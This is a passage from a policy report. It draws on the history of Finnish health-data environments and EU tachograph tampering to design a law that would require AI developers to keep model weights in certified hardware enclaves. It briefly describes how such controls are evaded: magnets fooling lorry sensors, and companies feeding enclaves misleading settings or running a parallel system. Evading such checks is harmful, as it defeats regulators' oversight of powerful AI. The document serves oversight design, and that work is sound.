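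International research suffered most clearly. No secure environment outside Finland met the law's requirements, so researchers struggled to join projects that combined Finnish and foreign records, according to the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*. Finland relaxed the rule in 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*, Findata can now let a project use another secure environment for a specific reason if the project meets certain criteria.

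The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025, creates a similar duty for all member states. Most of its rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029. Public bodies will give researchers access to personal health data only in secure environments that must log every access, and researchers may download only non-personal results. A shared standard should ease Finland's problem with foreign environments, at least inside the EU, but there are no results yet.

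Of the four mandates, Finland's is the closest to an encrypted-weights rule. The authorities hold the records and can refuse to send them anywhere unsuitable, so the rule is hard to evade even if nobody inspects researchers' laptops. Researchers can still write new analyses inside the certified environment without submitting each program for approval, much as AI researchers could experiment on a model whose weights they couldn't export.

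AI differs from the Finnish case because a developer may already have a readable copy of its model's weights. Finnish researchers also need future permits and have little to gain from stealing records, while an AI company could earn a lot from running a model without restrictions.

### Lorry drivers and magnets

The tachograph, a device that records when a lorry moves, offers the best evidence of what happens when the regulated company owns the certified device. EU law limits how long lorry drivers may work without rest, and both drivers and their employers can gain from falsifying tachograph records.

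The EU planned to require digital tachographs in new lorries from August 2004, but approved devices weren't ready and the requirement didn't take effect until May 2006. A device has to pass separate tests of security, function and interoperability before a national authority approves it. Approved workshops calibrate and seal each installation, and inspect it at least every two years.

The recorder gets its information from a sensor on the gearbox. Some drivers put a strong magnet beside the sensor, which made the recorder register a rest while they were driving on the motorway. The recorder's security still worked, but the data it stored and signed was false. From October 2012, new devices had to compare the sensor's signal with a second, independent source of motion data.

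"Smart" tachographs, compulsory in new lorries since June 2019, also record satellite positions and send a short radio message that an inspector can read as the lorry drives past. The message can reveal a sensor fault, a power cut or a conflict between sources of motion data. Officials aren't allowed to issue a fine based on the message alone, so they have to stop the lorry and inspect it. The next version became compulsory in new lorries in August 2023, but the service that authenticates the satellite signals still wasn't fully working, so the European Commission had to allow a transitional model.

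EU countries must check the records for at least 3% of drivers' working days, some at the roadside and some at companies' offices. For a driver who works 220 days a year, that averages six or seven days. Countries can meet the target because one roadside stop can cover the previous 56 days. The checks don't produce a reliable rate of tampering, because inspectors prefer to stop lorries that already look suspicious and may miss a well-hidden device.

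An AI company could likewise feed a genuine enclave misleading settings, or run a second system beside it. Power meters and network records are the equivalent of satellite positions and second sensors, because the company would have to falsify them too. But a server in a private building is harder to observe than a lorry, which has to use public roads where anyone can see it moving.

### Lessons for an enclave mandate

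These comparisons are limited in two ways. A till or tachograph does the same job for years, so its certificate stays useful, whereas an AI service may change its software every week. Also, the damage from a tampered-with till or tachograph usually stops when an inspector finds it, but if an AI developer makes even one readable copy of its weights during a lapse, discovering the breach later doesn't recover the copy.

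With those limits in mind, legislators should expect certified hardware to arrive late. Tills, smart meters and tachographs were all delayed, by months or years. Germany's till law set a fixed date, and tax offices had to leave the law unenforced for nine months. Smart meters had to wait for the BSI's confirmation, which delayed them by three years and gave opponents an order to challenge in court. An enclave law could combine the two approaches by setting a date for each type of accelerator only after independent laboratories have tested products that companies can buy. The statute should also define any temporary substitute, so that the regulator doesn't have to improvise one.

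Certification should cover where the device gets its information. German tills don't record sales that a business rings up elsewhere, and magnets stopped tachographs from detecting that a lorry was moving. Better cryptography would not have fixed either problem. The most valuable additions to an enclave mandate are therefore likely to be measures such as a complete chip register, rack-level power meters and tests of whether each setting changes the measurement.

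The law also has to secure enough inspectors. Germany had a target for till inspections but no agreement binding the states to it, and they missed it by more than 90% every year from 2018 to 2023. The EU legally required its members to carry out a minimum level of checks on drivers, and later made tachographs readable from the roadside. Attestation would give an AI regulator remote readings from the first day, but inspectors would still have to visit servers whose readings look wrong or don't arrive. A statute could set a minimum number of data-centre visits.

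Small or unusual users will need exceptions. Germany's new till bill exempts businesses that take little cash, and Finland had to make room for research that didn't fit its approved environments. Both exceptions came years after the original laws. An enclave mandate that covered everyone would probably end up with similar exceptions, and legislators could save hospitals and universities some trouble by including them from the start, with a size limit on each.

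Finally, before the duty begins, a government should decide how to measure success. Germany can't show that its till modules brought in any extra tax, and roadside checks can't show what share of all lorries have altered tachographs. An AI regulator could choose part of its inspections at random from the first year and publish how many found undeclared work or unapproved software. Random visits catch fewer cheats than visits to suspicious sites, but only they can show whether cheating is becoming less common.
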